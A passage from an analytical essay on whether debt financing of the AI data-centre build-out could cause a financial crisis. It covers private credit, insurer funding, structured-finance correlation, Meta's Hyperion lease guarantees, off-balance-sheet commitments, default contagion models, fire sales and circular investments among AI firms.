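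The amounts are fairly small. If these companies attracted no new money, kept all their loans and paid out 5 per cent every quarter entirely from bank credit, they would draw about $30 billion over a year, and their leverage would rise from 1.9 to 2.3. Large banks could supply that much. Borrowers that depend on private credit would be worse off, because a fund that is borrowing to repay its investors has little left for new loans. A scare about software loans could therefore deprive data-centre developers of money they had counted on, even if every data centre is full.

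### Life insurers and the gaps in the data

Life insurers have steadier funding than most lenders because policyholders often pay a penalty to cash in a policy early. But insurers have borrowed more from financial markets. This borrowing, which the Federal Reserve calls non-traditional liabilities, reached $531 billion at the end of 2025, up 15 per cent from a year earlier after inflation. It includes repo, cash from lending securities, loans from the government-sponsored Federal Home Loan Banks, and notes that insurers repay under a fixed contract. The total is small relative to insurers' assets, but about 37 per cent of those assets were hard to sell quickly in 2024.

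In the summer of 2007, investors ran on life insurers, withdrawing $18 billion from insurer-backed notes that let them decide at regular dates whether to stay invested. *Self-Fulfilling Runs* (Foley-Fisher, Narajabad and Verani, 2020) estimates that at least 40 per cent of the withdrawals happened because investors expected others to leave, which is close to the purely self-fulfilling run that Diamond and Dybvig described. An insurer facing such a run would probably sell its most liquid bonds first and keep its data-centre loans, so the selling would affect markets unrelated to AI.

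Nobody outside the firms can calculate how much AI debt falls due each year. The Federal Reserve's figure for AI borrowing covers public bonds and securities that large investors can resell to one another, but excludes more restricted private placements, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). *FSB Report Cautions Potential Cascading Market Risks Posed by Private Credit Vulnerabilities* quotes the Financial Stability Board as saying that private credit "remains untested to a prolonged economic downturn". The terms of the bank credit lines matter most, because a fund that can draw on its line for three more years is much less exposed to lenders withdrawing than one whose line expires next spring.

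## Debt believed safe and promises kept off the books

A run usually starts when lenders learn of a risk they had overlooked. In 2007 they learned that top-rated bonds could lose money, and that banks were backing investment vehicles that did not appear on the banks' balance sheets. AI companies now rely on highly rated project bonds and have made trillions of dollars of commitments that do not count as debt, so both kinds of surprise could happen again.

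### How two risky bonds can make a safe-looking one

Joshua Coval, Jakub Jurek and Erik Stafford explain in *The Economics of Structured Finance* (2009) why tranches could look safer than they were. An SPV might buy two bonds that each promise to pay 1 and each have a 10 per cent chance of paying nothing, then sell two claims on them. The junior claim fails if either bond defaults, while the senior claim fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim has a 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, chance of failing. If the bonds always default together, that chance is 10 per cent, and the senior claim is no safer than either bond.

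Most real loans lie somewhere in between. If each bond defaults with probability *p*, and the correlation between the defaults is *ρ*, then

chance that the senior claim fails = *p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

| Correlation between the defaults | Junior claim fails | Senior claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 19 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 0.2 | 17.2 per cent | 2.8 per cent |
| 0.5 | 14.5 per cent | 5.5 per cent |
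| 1 (always together) | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |

The two chances add up to 20 per cent in every row because tranching moves risk from one claim to the other without reducing it. A small error about correlation matters a great deal to the owner of the senior claim. At a correlation of 0.2, the senior claim is almost three times as likely to fail as its buyer thought.

The error grows when junior claims are pooled and divided again, as banks did with CDOs. Suppose an SPV buys the junior claims from two such pools and sells a new junior and senior claim against them. If all four bonds are independent, the new senior claim fails 3.6 per cent of the time (0.19 × 0.19). If the bonds move together, it fails 10 per cent of the time. Underestimating the bonds' default risk also does more damage at this level. If the bonds are independent but each has a 20 per cent chance of default, the original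 senior claim fails 4 per cent of the time and the repackaged one 13 per cent.

Rating agencies had little evidence for estimating the correlation between defaults, since American house prices had not fallen nationwide in the decades their data covered. Their ratings also ignored the economic conditions in which a bond was likely to fail. A senior claim fails when many borrowers default at once, which happens mostly in deep recessions, when investors can least afford a loss. *Economic Catastrophe Bonds* (2009) argued that investors should therefore demand much more interest on such a claim than on an ordinary bond with the same chance of default. It found that investors in senior slices of company debt had not been getting this extra interest.

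A pool of data-centre loans can have the same weakness. If every tenant's rent depends on demand for AI, defaults could be highly correlated even in a pool that looks diversified, with twenty buildings in twenty states.

### Why nobody examined the bonds

Few investors studied the mortgages behind their AAA bonds, although they could have. Tri Vi Dang, Gary Gorton and Bengt Holmström argue in *Ignorance, Debt and Financial Crises* (2012) that this was reasonable for a while. They call debt "information-insensitive" when nobody can gain enough from investigating it to cover the cost.

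Suppose a borrower owes 80 and has pledged an asset that will be worth 100 with 99 per cent probability and 60 otherwise. The debt is worth 79.8 on average. Investigating saves a buyer from overpaying by 19.8 in one case out of a hundred, so it is worth about 0.2. If investigating costs 0.5, no buyer will do it.

Suppose bad news raises the chance of the low value to 5 per cent. The information is now worth 0.95, which is more than it costs to investigate. A lender can avoid investigating by lending only 60, which the asset covers even at its low value. The borrower then loses a quarter of its funding, although the asset's average value has fallen only from 99.6 to 98. This helps explain why repo lenders raised their haircuts so sharply, or stopped lending, after fairly modest news about mortgages.

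According to the theory, debt that nobody examines is convenient in normal times because buyers need not fear that sellers know more than they do, so more disclosure can destroy the market it is supposed to protect. During nineteenth-century panics, American bank clearing houses stopped publishing the accounts of individual member banks, which may have prevented runs on the weakest. But the theory does not show that ignorance was always an efficient choice, since some investors before 2007 may simply have trusted a credit rating that was wrong.

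### What the AAA bonds finally lost

In *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2018), Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig checked how wrong the grades were. They tracked payments on American private mortgage-backed securities issued up to 2008 through the end of 2013. Most of the securities were originally graded AAA, and these had lost 2.3 per cent on average by then. The AAA securities made from subprime loans lost less than the AAA average.

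That finding is hard to reconcile with the common belief that these securities were worthless. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. Both findings can be right, because an agency downgrades a bond once a loss becomes likely, even a small one. Market prices fell much further than payments did. Richard Stanton and Nancy Wallace showed in *The Bear's Lair* (2011) that the price of insuring AAA subprime bonds during the crisis was inconsistent with any reasonable forecast of mortgage defaults.

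Losses were much higher on CDOs built from mortgage and other asset-backed bonds. Larry Cordell, Yilin Huang and Meredith Williams estimated in *Collateral Damage* (2011) that investors would have to write off about $420 billion of the $641 billion of these CDOs they studied, or nearly two-thirds. These repackaged claims were the most sensitive to mistakes about how likely the underlying bonds were to default together, and Citigroup and Merrill Lynch had kept large amounts of them. The losses Ospina and Uhlig measured would also have been higher if the Federal Reserve had not cut interest rates to almost zero and the government had not supported the housing market, because more households would have defaulted.

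An average loss of 2.3 per cent is also large for a firm that bought its bonds almost entirely with borrowed money. With leverage of 40, it would wipe out more than nine-tenths of the owners' equity. An insurer or pension fund that held the same bonds without borrowing could wait and get almost all its money back. So the belief that ordinary AAA mortgage bonds were perfectly safe did more harm than the defaults, because it led firms to borrow so heavily against them.

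### The vehicles that banks took back

In August 2007, investors stopped buying commercial paper from vehicles, many of which banks had set up. A vehicle earned the difference between the interest it received on long-term assets and the interest it paid on short-term paper, and the bank collected fees. To reassure buyers of the paper, the bank usually promised to lend to the vehicle or buy its assets if the vehicle could not sell new paper.

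The bank would have needed much more capital to hold the same bonds itself. Under the American rules from 2004, a bank needed $8 of capital for $100 of ordinary loans, but only $0.80 if it had only promised short-term support for $100 of loans in a vehicle. If those assets fell to $95 and investors refused to renew the vehicle's commercial paper, the bank had to pay $100 for assets worth $95. Its $5 loss was more than six times the capital it had set aside.

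In *Securitization without Risk Transfer* (2013), Viral Acharya, Philipp Schnabl and Gustavo Suarez found that only about 2.5 per cent of the asset-backed commercial paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008, and that the defaults came from vehicles with weaker guarantees. Nearly all the outside investors got their money back because the banks took the assets, and the losses, onto their own books. When the market seized up in August 2007, shares fell further at banks whose vehicles were large relative to their equity, evidently because investors had worked out that the banks bore the risk.

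Some banks paid even where they had no full legal obligation. The sponsoring bank typically guaranteed only part of a structured investment vehicle's debt. In December 2007 Citigroup nevertheless announced that it would take $49 billion of assets from its vehicles onto its balance sheet. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*, the purpose was to prevent ratings downgrades and fire sales. The amount was about 2 per cent of Citigroup's assets, and the bank took it on just as it was writing down its CDOs and looking for new capital. HSBC, a British bank, had announced a similar rescue the month before. A bank that let its vehicle fail would have saved money on the vehicle but lost the trust of everyone who lent to the bank itself.

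The contract therefore sets only a minimum for what a sponsor may end up paying. A hyperscaler that planned to keep borrowing would face similar pressure to support a vehicle it could legally abandon.

### Who pays if Meta leaves Hyperion

Bankers now describe off-balance-sheet debt as the "go-to" for AI data-centre deals, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The hyperscaler typically takes a minority stake in a vehicle and signs a long lease or a contract to buy computing capacity. Private investors provide the rest of the equity, and the vehicle borrows against the promised payments. The BIS calls this "shadow borrowing", because the payments resemble debt but mostly stay out of the hyperscaler's accounts.

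Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana is the best-known case. Funds run by the private-credit manager Blue Owl own 80 per cent of the venture and Meta owns 20 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026).

| Part of the deal | Terms |
|---|---|
| Debt | About $27 billion of bonds due in 2049 |
| Lease | Four years from about 2029, which Meta can extend repeatedly |
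| Meta's guarantee | Up to $28 billion, for the first 16 years of operation |
| Credit grade | A+ |
| Yield at issue | 6.58 per cent |

The short lease keeps most of the obligation out of Meta's accounts. Under American accounting rules, a company records a lease only once it can use the building, and counts only the rent it is reasonably certain to pay. A 20-year lease would add 20 years of rent to its liabilities, but a four-year lease with options to extend may add only four. Meta must record the vehicle's debt only if it controls the activities that most affect the vehicle's results, and Meta says it does not.

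Few lenders would finance a giant building for 24 years backed only by a four-year lease. Meta therefore gave a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the difference if it leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount. A company records such a guarantee as part of its lease liability only if it will probably have to pay. The guarantee's $28 billion maximum appears only in the footnotes of Meta's accounts, according to SoftwareSeni's *What the BIS warning about AI infrastructure financing means*. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) explains that companies like combining short leases with guarantees partly because they do not want to commit to the same building for twenty years when AI hardware lasts only four to six.

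The table uses invented numbers to show how the guarantee works. Meta has guaranteed that the campus will be worth at least 26, which is what the venture owes when Meta leaves.

| What happens | Meta pays | Lenders receive | Left for the owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| The campus is worth 35 | nothing | 26 | 9 |
| The campus is worth 15 and Meta honours the guarantee | 11 | 26 | nothing |
| The campus is worth 15 and Meta cannot pay | nothing | 15 | nothing |

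So during the first 16 years, the lenders lose money mainly if Meta cannot pay and the campus is worth less than the debt. Their claim resembles the senior claim on two bonds, because it fails only if both protections fail. These protections are correlated, because the most likely cause of serious trouble at Meta is a collapse in AI, which would also leave few other tenants for the campus. After the guarantee ends, the lenders depend more on the campus, but by then the venture should have repaid much of the debt.

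Meta could afford the payment today. It earned about $60 billion in 2025, so the full $28 billion would take less than half of that year's profit. It had about $59 billion of its own bonds outstanding at the end of the year, and recording the Hyperion debt would have raised that total by nearly half. Citigroup had thin capital and had to find $49 billion for its vehicles within months, whereas Meta is very profitable and would pay for Hyperion only after construction and at least four years of use.

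The arrangement was expensive for Meta. In the same month as the Hyperion sale, Meta sold $30 billion of its own bonds, and the longest of them paid about 1.1 percentage points more than Treasuries. The Hyperion bonds paid 2¼ points more than Treasuries, according to Furman. On $27 billion, the gap costs Meta a little over $300 million a year. In return, Meta can leave the arrangement after four years and report less debt. Lenders charged more for the Hyperion bonds, so they had clearly noticed that these were not ordinary Meta bonds.

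### Why the Fed and the ECB get different totals

Hyperion is one of many such contracts. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion of these commitments at seven companies, according to *Fed's first close look at AI buildout finds $3 trillion of commitments* (Lichtenberg, 2026). More than $1 trillion is in signed leases that have not yet started, and more than $2 trillion is in residual value guarantees and take-or-pay contracts. A take-or-pay contract requires a company to pay for a fixed quantity of goods or services, such as chips or computing, whether or not it uses them.

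Days later the ECB estimated the total at more than $4 trillion. Both figures run to the middle of 2026. The ECB's sample includes all seven of the Federal Reserve's companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle) and adds Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic buys a lot of computing, so it may account for a good part of the gap, but Lichtenberg notes that the two institutions also use different methods. Each gives its total only as "more than" a round number, so the true gap could be well above or below $1 trillion.

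The commitments have grown quickly. At the end of 2025, the five largest American hyperscalers had $662 billion of data-centre leases that had not yet started, according to Moody's figures reported by Shaping Tomorrow. That was equal to 113 per cent of the companies' debt, as adjusted by Moody's. Six months later, the Federal Reserve's figure was more than $1 trillion. Its sample is slightly wider, which explains some of the increase but probably not most of it.

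The $3 trillion or $4 trillion cannot simply be added to the companies' recorded debt. The Federal Reserve warns that the figures are "not directly comparable" with debt, partly because it has not discounted them. Discounting converts a future payment into the smaller sum that would cover it if invested today. The Federal Reserve would count a lease that costs 10 a year for 15 years as 150. If the first payment is due in four years and the interest rate is 6 per cent, the lease is worth only about 82 today.

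The total also combines certain and uncertain payments. Rent under a signed lease will almost certainly fall due, whereas a guarantee costs nothing if the building keeps its value. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve accordingly described the $3 trillion as a "potential maximum nominal value". A take-or-pay contract also brings the company something in return. A cloud company that must buy chips it can rent out at a profit is in a better position than one that must repay a loan for worn-out chips.

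Adding commitments to debt can also count the same money several times. Suppose an AI company promises to pay a cloud company 50 for computing, the cloud company promises a developer 40 in rent, and the developer has borrowed 30 to build the data centre. The three obligations add up to 120, but a single stream of payments covers them all, and the lenders can lose at most 30. The ECB's count is more likely to include obligations covered by the same payments because it includes both buyers and sellers of computing.

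These commitments are still risky. In the example, the cloud company owes its 40 even if the AI company stops paying, so a fall in demand turns two matching promises into a plain debt. Guarantees are also likely to fall due together. Chip makers often guarantee the resale value of the chips that smaller companies pledge as collateral, according to 樊, and the Federal Reserve infers that chip makers' exposure to a downturn could be far larger than their recorded liabilities. A guarantee costs a chip maker most when used chips are cheap, which is also when it will struggle to sell new ones. An accountant who judges each guarantee alone may reasonably conclude that a payment is unlikely and record nothing, but the chance that many come due at once is much higher than that judgment suggests.

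The ECB's bad scenario unfolds more slowly than the 2007 crisis did. If AI earnings disappoint, the ECB expects that the debt behind the build-out "would gradually be recognised on balance sheets", worsening the companies' leverage and credit ratings. A company whose accounts deteriorate over several years has time to cancel projects and raise capital, whereas Citigroup had about four months between the first trouble in commercial paper and its announcement.

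### Whether wary lenders prevent a crisis

Furman argued in November 2026 that financial crises begin with assets that everyone believes to be safe. Many people in 2006 thought house prices were too high, but few worried about the AAA bonds made from mortgages, and firms used those bonds as collateral for overnight loans. Furman thinks that without such bonds, the housing bust would have sharply reduced home building but not caused a financial crisis. The AI build-out seems to him more like the home building than the bonds, since companies pay for it with their own cash, shares, and long-term loans from investors who know they may lose money.

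His evidence is what the weaker borrowers have to pay. CoreWeave borrows to buy Nvidia chips, which it rents out. It issued unsecured bonds at an interest rate of 9.6 per cent, and by late November they yielded about 15 per cent. Insuring against its default with a CDS costs about 12 per cent of the insured amount each year. The same insurance for Oracle, which is borrowing heavily to build data centres for OpenAI, costs about 3 per cent a year, roughly four times what it did a year earlier.

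A rough rule turns these prices into probabilities:

yearly chance of default ≈ yearly cost of insurance ÷ share of the debt lost in a default

On the usual assumption that lenders lose 60 per cent of what they are owed in a default, the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt implies a 20 per cent chance of default each year, or about two in three over five years. Oracle's implies 5 per cent a year, or a little under one in four over five years. The true chances are probably lower, since sellers of insurance charge extra for taking the risk. Still, nobody lending at these prices can think the loan is safe.

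Some losses have also happened already. If a 9.6 per cent bond has five years to run and investors now demand 15 per cent, its price must fall to about 82 per cent of face value, an 18 per cent loss for its owners before any default. A fund that reports its assets at market prices has fewer losses left to reveal than one that waits to write them down. Concern extends well beyond bondholders. When the Federal Reserve surveyed 23 contacts at banks, funds and other firms in September and October, 87 per cent named AI as a salient risk to the financial system, up from 50 per cent in May.

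Lenders were also wary of the weakest borrowers before 2008. In January and February 2007, an index that tracked the cost of insuring the riskier slices of subprime bonds lost about a third of its value. The AAA version hardly moved until the summer. Anyone who looked only at the risky slices in February could have concluded that investors were alert and the system therefore safe. Lehman is a harder case for Furman. In August 2008, insuring against Lehman's default cost about 3 per cent a year, roughly what it costs for Oracle now. Investors had been nervous about the bank for months, and its failure still set off the worst week of the crisis. Furman could answer that the real surprise came at the Reserve Primary Fund, whose savers had thought their money was safe. That is a good answer, but it means that ruling out a crisis requires knowing who has lent to a risky borrower and what those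 lenders have promised to others, as well as the price of the borrower's debt.

There is much less information on that question. Barr warned that opaque financing "can exacerbate selloffs when investor sentiment shifts", because it is hard to know where the risk is. The ECB also calls AI financing opaque, and blames interlinked ownership and companies' commitments to buy from and finance one another. *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit* (Volkova, 2026) reports that Lisa Cook, another Federal Reserve governor, said in October that private credit did not seem to add to the risks in the financial system for the moment. But she too wanted more information about the market, which a high yield on CoreWeave's bonds cannot provide.

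Furman's own argument points to debt that investors consider safe. CoreWeave's debt does not fit that description, but the Hyperion bonds come closer. Their A+ grade means that the rating agency considers default very unlikely, yet their extra yield of 2¼ points was about what investors then demanded on BB bonds, which are below the lowest grade that many cautious institutions may buy. The gap does not prove that the grade is wrong. Investors also wanted a higher yield because the sale was exceptionally large, the structure was new and the building did not exist yet. Within days they bid the price up to about 110 per cent of face value, so some of the initial yield was more than they required. The ECB has since noted that the extra yield on the hyperscalers' own bonds has widened, and its comparison with 2008 includes credit grades that bond investors may not believe.

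A buyer who sees both the high yield and the high grade may be wary and buy anyway. American rules require a life insurer to hold capital of about 0.7 per cent of the value of an A+ bond, before adjustments for the rest of its portfolio, and between 3 and 6 per cent for bonds in the BB range. A bond with an A+ grade and a BB yield is therefore very attractive to an insurer. Banks liked AAA mortgage bonds for much the same reason, since the bonds paid slightly more than other AAA debt and required the same small amount of capital. In such cases the market price can reflect the risk fully while the capital held against it is too small.

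People disagree about whether insurers are good owners of this debt. Slok (2026), the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, argues that insurers and pension funds are well suited to holding it. A fund whose obligations run for 20 years can finance a data centre with a 20-year useful life more safely than a bank that relies on overnight deposits, and research has found that insurers tend to keep assets in downturns when others sell. Slok is not neutral, because Apollo owns a large life insurer and lends to AI projects. The point about maturity is sound, but it applies better to the building than to the short-lived chips inside.

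In *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble*, Dayen (2026) argues that private-equity firms can put bad loans in the same insurers. State guaranty funds promise to pay policyholders if an insurer fails, and this promise, too, appears in no technology company's accounts. It gives policyholders less reason to watch what the insurer buys. "Bailout" slightly overstates the arrangement, because the funds raise their money from other insurers and cover each customer only up to a limit, typically $250,000 for an annuity. But many states let insurers deduct what they pay into the funds from their taxes over time, so taxpayers bear part of the cost.

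Furman is probably right about the loans to CoreWeave and similar companies, because the lenders charge heavily for the risk and most of them have modest leverage. His argument is weaker for the highly rated project bonds, and it would fail if insurers and funds began pledging those bonds on a large scale as collateral for short-term loans, as dealers did with AAA mortgage bonds. Life insurers already borrow through repo, but no regulator publishes how much AI debt they pledge as collateral.

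## Concentration, links between firms and forced sales

A loss at one firm can reach others in three ways. The firm may fail to pay what it owes them. The other firms may own the same kind of asset, so the same bad news hurts them all. Or the firm may have to sell assets quickly, in a fire sale, and push down the price of assets the others also own. All three happened in September 2008, and they are easy to confuse, but each requires different evidence. Contracts show who would bear the loss from unpaid debts, and portfolios show which firms share an exposure. Judging the danger of a fire sale requires knowing who would have to sell and who could afford to buy.

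### How an unpaid debt travels

Firms often owe money in chains or circles, so what one of them can pay depends on what the others pay it. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, showed how to work out all the payments together. Their rules follow bankruptcy law. A firm pays its debts in full if it can. Otherwise it hands over everything it has, its creditors share the money in proportion to their claims, and its owners get nothing:

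payment by a firm = the smaller of (what it owes) and (its own cash + what others pay it)

Suppose firm A has 4 and owes firm B 10. Apart from what A owes it, B has 3, and it owes firm C 10. Apart from what B owes it, C has 5, and it owes 14 to outsiders, such as depositors. A can pay only 4, so B has 7 and pays all of it to C. C then has 12 and fails too, leaving the outsiders 2 short. If C owed outsiders only 11, it would survive with 1 to spare.

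| Firm | Equity if everyone paid in full | Loss that reaches it | Loss it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| C, owing 14 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C, owing 11 | 4 | 3 | nothing |

The chain stops at the first firm whose equity is larger than the loss that reaches it.

Circles of debt are harder to work out, because a default by C may in turn cause losses for A. Eisenberg and Noe's method starts by assuming that every firm pays in full and finds the firms that cannot. It then recalculates the payments with those firms in default, and repeats until no new firm fails. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments always exists and, under mild conditions, that only one does.

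A 1999 draft of their paper gives the example of Kuwait's Souk al-Manakh, an unofficial stock market where traders paid with post-dated cheques. The market collapsed in 1982 after prices fell by 40 per cent. The traders had written about 29,000 cheques and owed one another more than four times the country's GDP. The total was that large partly because many traders were both debtors and creditors, and they stood to lose far less once those debts were offset.

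In the basic model, defaults only distribute an existing loss. A's shortfall of 6 costs B's owners 3, C's owners 1 and the outsiders 2. Real bankruptcies add further costs. If legal fees and delays use up 2 of B's money, C receives 5 instead of 7 and fails even if it owes only 11. The calculation needs a complete list of who owes what to whom, which *Mathematical Modeling of Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2019) describes as a strong assumption.

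### Why default chains rarely explain a crisis

Having many creditors can make a firm's failure more or less dangerous, depending on the size of the loss. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) compares networks in which every bank borrows from all the others with networks in which each borrows from only one.

Dense links between banks prevent failures when a loss is small but cause more of them when it is large. Suppose each bank has equity of 4, and one fails with 12 of its debt unpaid. A single lender would lose all 12 and fail, while four lenders would lose 3 each and survive. If the unpaid debt is instead 40, eight lenders would lose 5 each and all fail. A single lender would also fail, but if it owed little to other banks, most of the loss would fall on its depositors and other outside creditors, and the other seven banks would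 survive.

This result applies to unsecured debts, which a borrower either pays or defaults on. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that supply links between ordinary producers work differently. The effect of these links depends on whether a few firms have far more connections than the rest.

The first loss must be large to set off a chain of defaults. *How likely is contagion in financial networks?* (Young and Glasserman, 2014) estimates the likelihood of such a chain from each firm's size, its leverage and the share of its debts that it owes to other financial firms. For example, a bank might have assets of 100 and equity of 10, and owe a fifth of its debts to other financial firms. If two of its lenders each have assets of 50 and equity of 5, they must lose at least 10 in total on their loans to the bank for both to be ruined. Financial firms bear only a fifth of any shortfall in the bank's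 repayments, so the shortfall must be at least 50. The bank's equity absorbs the first 10 of its losses, so the bank would have to lose at least 60 per cent of its assets. A 10 per cent fall in the lenders' own assets would ruin them even if the bank repaid them in full.

Chains of defaults are more dangerous when the first firm to fail is much larger than its lenders, is highly leveraged and owes most of its debts to financial firms. Young and Glasserman also stress that their basic calculation omits factors such as bankruptcy costs and the fall in a debt's market value when its borrower merely looks weaker.

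Lehman's failure fits this account. Glasserman and Young (2016), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, judge that its most important direct victim was the Reserve Primary Fund, and that the days that followed looked more like a run than a series of defaults. Wallison likewise observes that Lehman's broken contracts caused no known large losses at other firms. But the authorities stepped in within days, so nobody knows how many defaults would have followed otherwise.

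### The same assets and a falling price

Forced sales can spread losses between firms that owe one another nothing. In the first week of August 2007, hedge funds that chose shares by computer model lost heavily, and some closed. Glasserman and Young explain that some funds had to raise cash, perhaps because of mortgage losses, and sold the American shares that were easiest to sell. Other funds with similar models owned similar shares, so they lost money and sold too. The turmoil lasted only a few days.

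Specialised assets have fewer possible buyers than shares do. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained in *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity* (1992) why such an asset can sell for a low price even when everyone knows what it is worth. The firms that could make the best use of it are usually in the same industry as the seller. If the whole industry is in trouble, they have no money to spend, so the asset goes to an outsider who has less use for it. Todd Pulvino tested the idea on used aircraft in *Do Asset Fire Sales Exist?* (1998). Airlines short of money got roughly 10 to 20 per cent less for their planes than other airlines did, and were more likely to sell to outsiders, especially in a downturn.

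Robin Greenwood, Augustin Landier and David Thesmar applied similar reasoning to banks in *Vulnerable Banks* (2015). In their model, a bank that has lost money sells assets until its leverage is back to normal, and its sales lower prices for every other owner. A bank does the most harm if it is large, highly leveraged and heavily exposed to the first shock, and holds many assets that other leveraged banks also own.

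The table shows an invented example. Ten firms each own 100 of the same bond and have leverage of 10, and every 100 of sales lowers the price by 1 per cent. Bad news first lowers the price by 1 per cent.

| Round | Further fall in price | Equity left at each firm | Bonds each firm then sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad news | 1.0 per cent | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| First sales | 0.9 per cent | 8.2 | 7.3 |
| Second sales | 0.7 per cent | 7.6 | 5.4 |
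| Third sales | 0.5 per cent | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| All later sales | 1.0 per cent | 6.5 | 6.1 |

The price falls by about 4 per cent in total. Each firm loses 1 from the bad news and about 2.5 from the selling. With leverage of 2, firms would need to sell very little, and the price would fall by 1.1 per cent. The fall is also small if there are more buyers. If 100 of sales lowers the price by 0.2 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the total fall is 1.2 per cent, even with leverage of 10. Real firms can also wait or raise new capital, so a model in which everyone sells at once probably exaggerates the damage.

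### AIG's collateral calls

AIG shows how unpaid debts, shared exposure and fire sales can combine. It had sold credit default swaps on CDOs, and many of these swaps required it to hand over cash as collateral when the market price of an insured CDO fell, even if the CDO had not defaulted.

Suppose AIG has insured a CDO with a face value of 100 and must hand over cash to cover any fall in its price beyond the first 4. If the price falls to 90, AIG owes 6, and if it falls to 70, AIG owes 26. If a rating agency downgrades AIG, the allowance of 4 may shrink or disappear, so AIG owes more cash just when borrowing is hardest. Goldman Sachs made the first large demand, for $1.8 billion, in July 2007.

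Collateral calls brought AIG down, although according to Glasserman and Young, losses on most of the assets it had insured had not reached the level at which it would owe a payout. The calls depended on the prices of mortgage securities, which fire sales by other firms had lowered. AIG was also directly exposed to mortgages, because it had lent out securities that belonged to its life insurers and invested much of the cash it received in mortgage bonds. It was rescued mainly because the banks that had bought its protection stood to lose money if it defaulted. Regulators did not fully know whom AIG owed. AIG would have looked fairly safe until the last weeks before its rescue in a calculation of default chains that counted only actual defaults.

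### AI companies that invest in their customers

AI companies have unusually close financial ties with one another. *Circular relationships among AI firms*, an October 2026 BIS study by Frost, Kansal and colleagues, began with 1,246 AI firms and found 972 cases between 2021 and 2025 in which one had invested in another. It calls such a relationship circular if the two firms also traded with each other at any time in those five years.

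| Measure, 2021 to 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| AI firms' investments that went to other AI firms, by value | 28.7 per cent |
| Investment in AI firms that came from other AI firms, by value | 55.2 per cent |
| Deals between AI firms that were circular, by number | 16.1 per cent |
| Deals between AI firms that were circular, by value | 46.4 per cent |

In 64 per cent of the circular relationships, the investor was also a supplier to the company it had invested in. Larger deals were more often circular. Multiplying 46.4 per cent by 55.2 per cent suggests that circular deals accounted for about a quarter of all money invested in AI firms.

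Frost and colleagues' figure for circular funding is probably too high as a measure of suppliers' own money. When several investors join a funding round, the data do not show how much each paid, so they count the whole round as circular if any AI investor in it trades with the company. If a chip maker that trades with the company provides one-fortieth of a round, the whole round counts as circular. But their figures leave out guarantees and promises to buy computing, which can tie firms together more tightly than shareholdings do.

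Nvidia owned about 7 per cent of its customer CoreWeave in mid-2025, a stake worth about $3 billion that September, according to Fortune (2025). While the boom lasts, CoreWeave uses its shareholders' money and much larger loans to buy chips, which it rents to customers that include OpenAI, in which Nvidia has also invested. Nvidia profits from the chips, and its stake gains value as CoreWeave grows. Nvidia has also promised that until 2032 it will buy any computing capacity CoreWeave cannot sell, which reassures CoreWeave's lenders.

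If OpenAI then needed less computing, losses would spread through the same ties. CoreWeave would have idle chips and stop ordering new ones. The same drop in demand would reduce Nvidia's sales and the value of its stake, and require it to pay for the unsold capacity. CoreWeave's lenders would hold collateral that was worth less just as the promised payments behind their loans became less certain.

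A supplier that invests in a customer can lose much less cash than it writes off if the customer fails. Suppose a chip maker invests 10 in a customer, which spends the 10 on chips that cost 3 to make. The chip maker reports a profit of 7 and owns shares worth 10. If the customer fails, the chip maker writes off 10 but has lost only 3 in cash. The write-off would shock investors who valued the company on its reported profit, but it might barely concern the company's own lenders. The customer's lenders would bear a separate loss.

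Nvidia's investments have grown well beyond CoreWeave. Its stakes in other companies rose from $35.1 billion in January 2026 to $93.9 billion in July, according to *AI 순환 거래란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article based on company filings. Some of the increase must come from higher share prices. Even if the whole increase were new cash that returned as chip orders, it would equal only about a quarter of Nvidia's $216 billion in sales in the financial year to January 2026.

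In August, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of payments for a site in Ohio that OpenAI will use and where Nvidia is the only chip supplier. OpenAI will pay rent to an energy company linked to SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. On 1 October, SoftBank sent OpenAI $10 billion that it had raised by selling bonds. A stake that loses value does not oblige its owner to pay anyone, so it absorbs losses as equity does in Eisenberg and Noe's chain, whereas a guarantee or a bond passes losses on because it obliges the firm to pay. The guarantee would require cash later than AIG's contracts did if Nvidia has to pay only after OpenAI misses a payment.

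How far the losses from unpaid bills would spread depends on the finances of the companies owed the money. OpenAI has promised Oracle up to $300 billion for computing over five years from 2027, according to the business news site Quartz, and Oracle has borrowed to build the data centres. Oracle must pay its own lenders and landlords whether or not OpenAI pays in full. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta could absorb much larger shortfalls. The bond manager Pimco found in May that four of the five hyperscalers had very little debt, net of cash, relative to their earnings, as International Banker (2026) reports. The fifth, Oracle, has much heavier debts. If an AI lab failed to pay, the losses would therefore probably stop at the four stronger companies, but they could pass through Oracle, CoreWeave or a small developer to their lenders.

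*The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models companies racing for a few dominant positions and estimates that they invest about 50 per cent more than is efficient. It also finds that one firm's failure can spread to others, especially in a concentrated network. The estimate of overinvestment depends on the assumption that a few winners will take most of the revenue. If several labs can earn good profits, more of the investment will pay for itself.

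### Separate loans that depend on the same tenants

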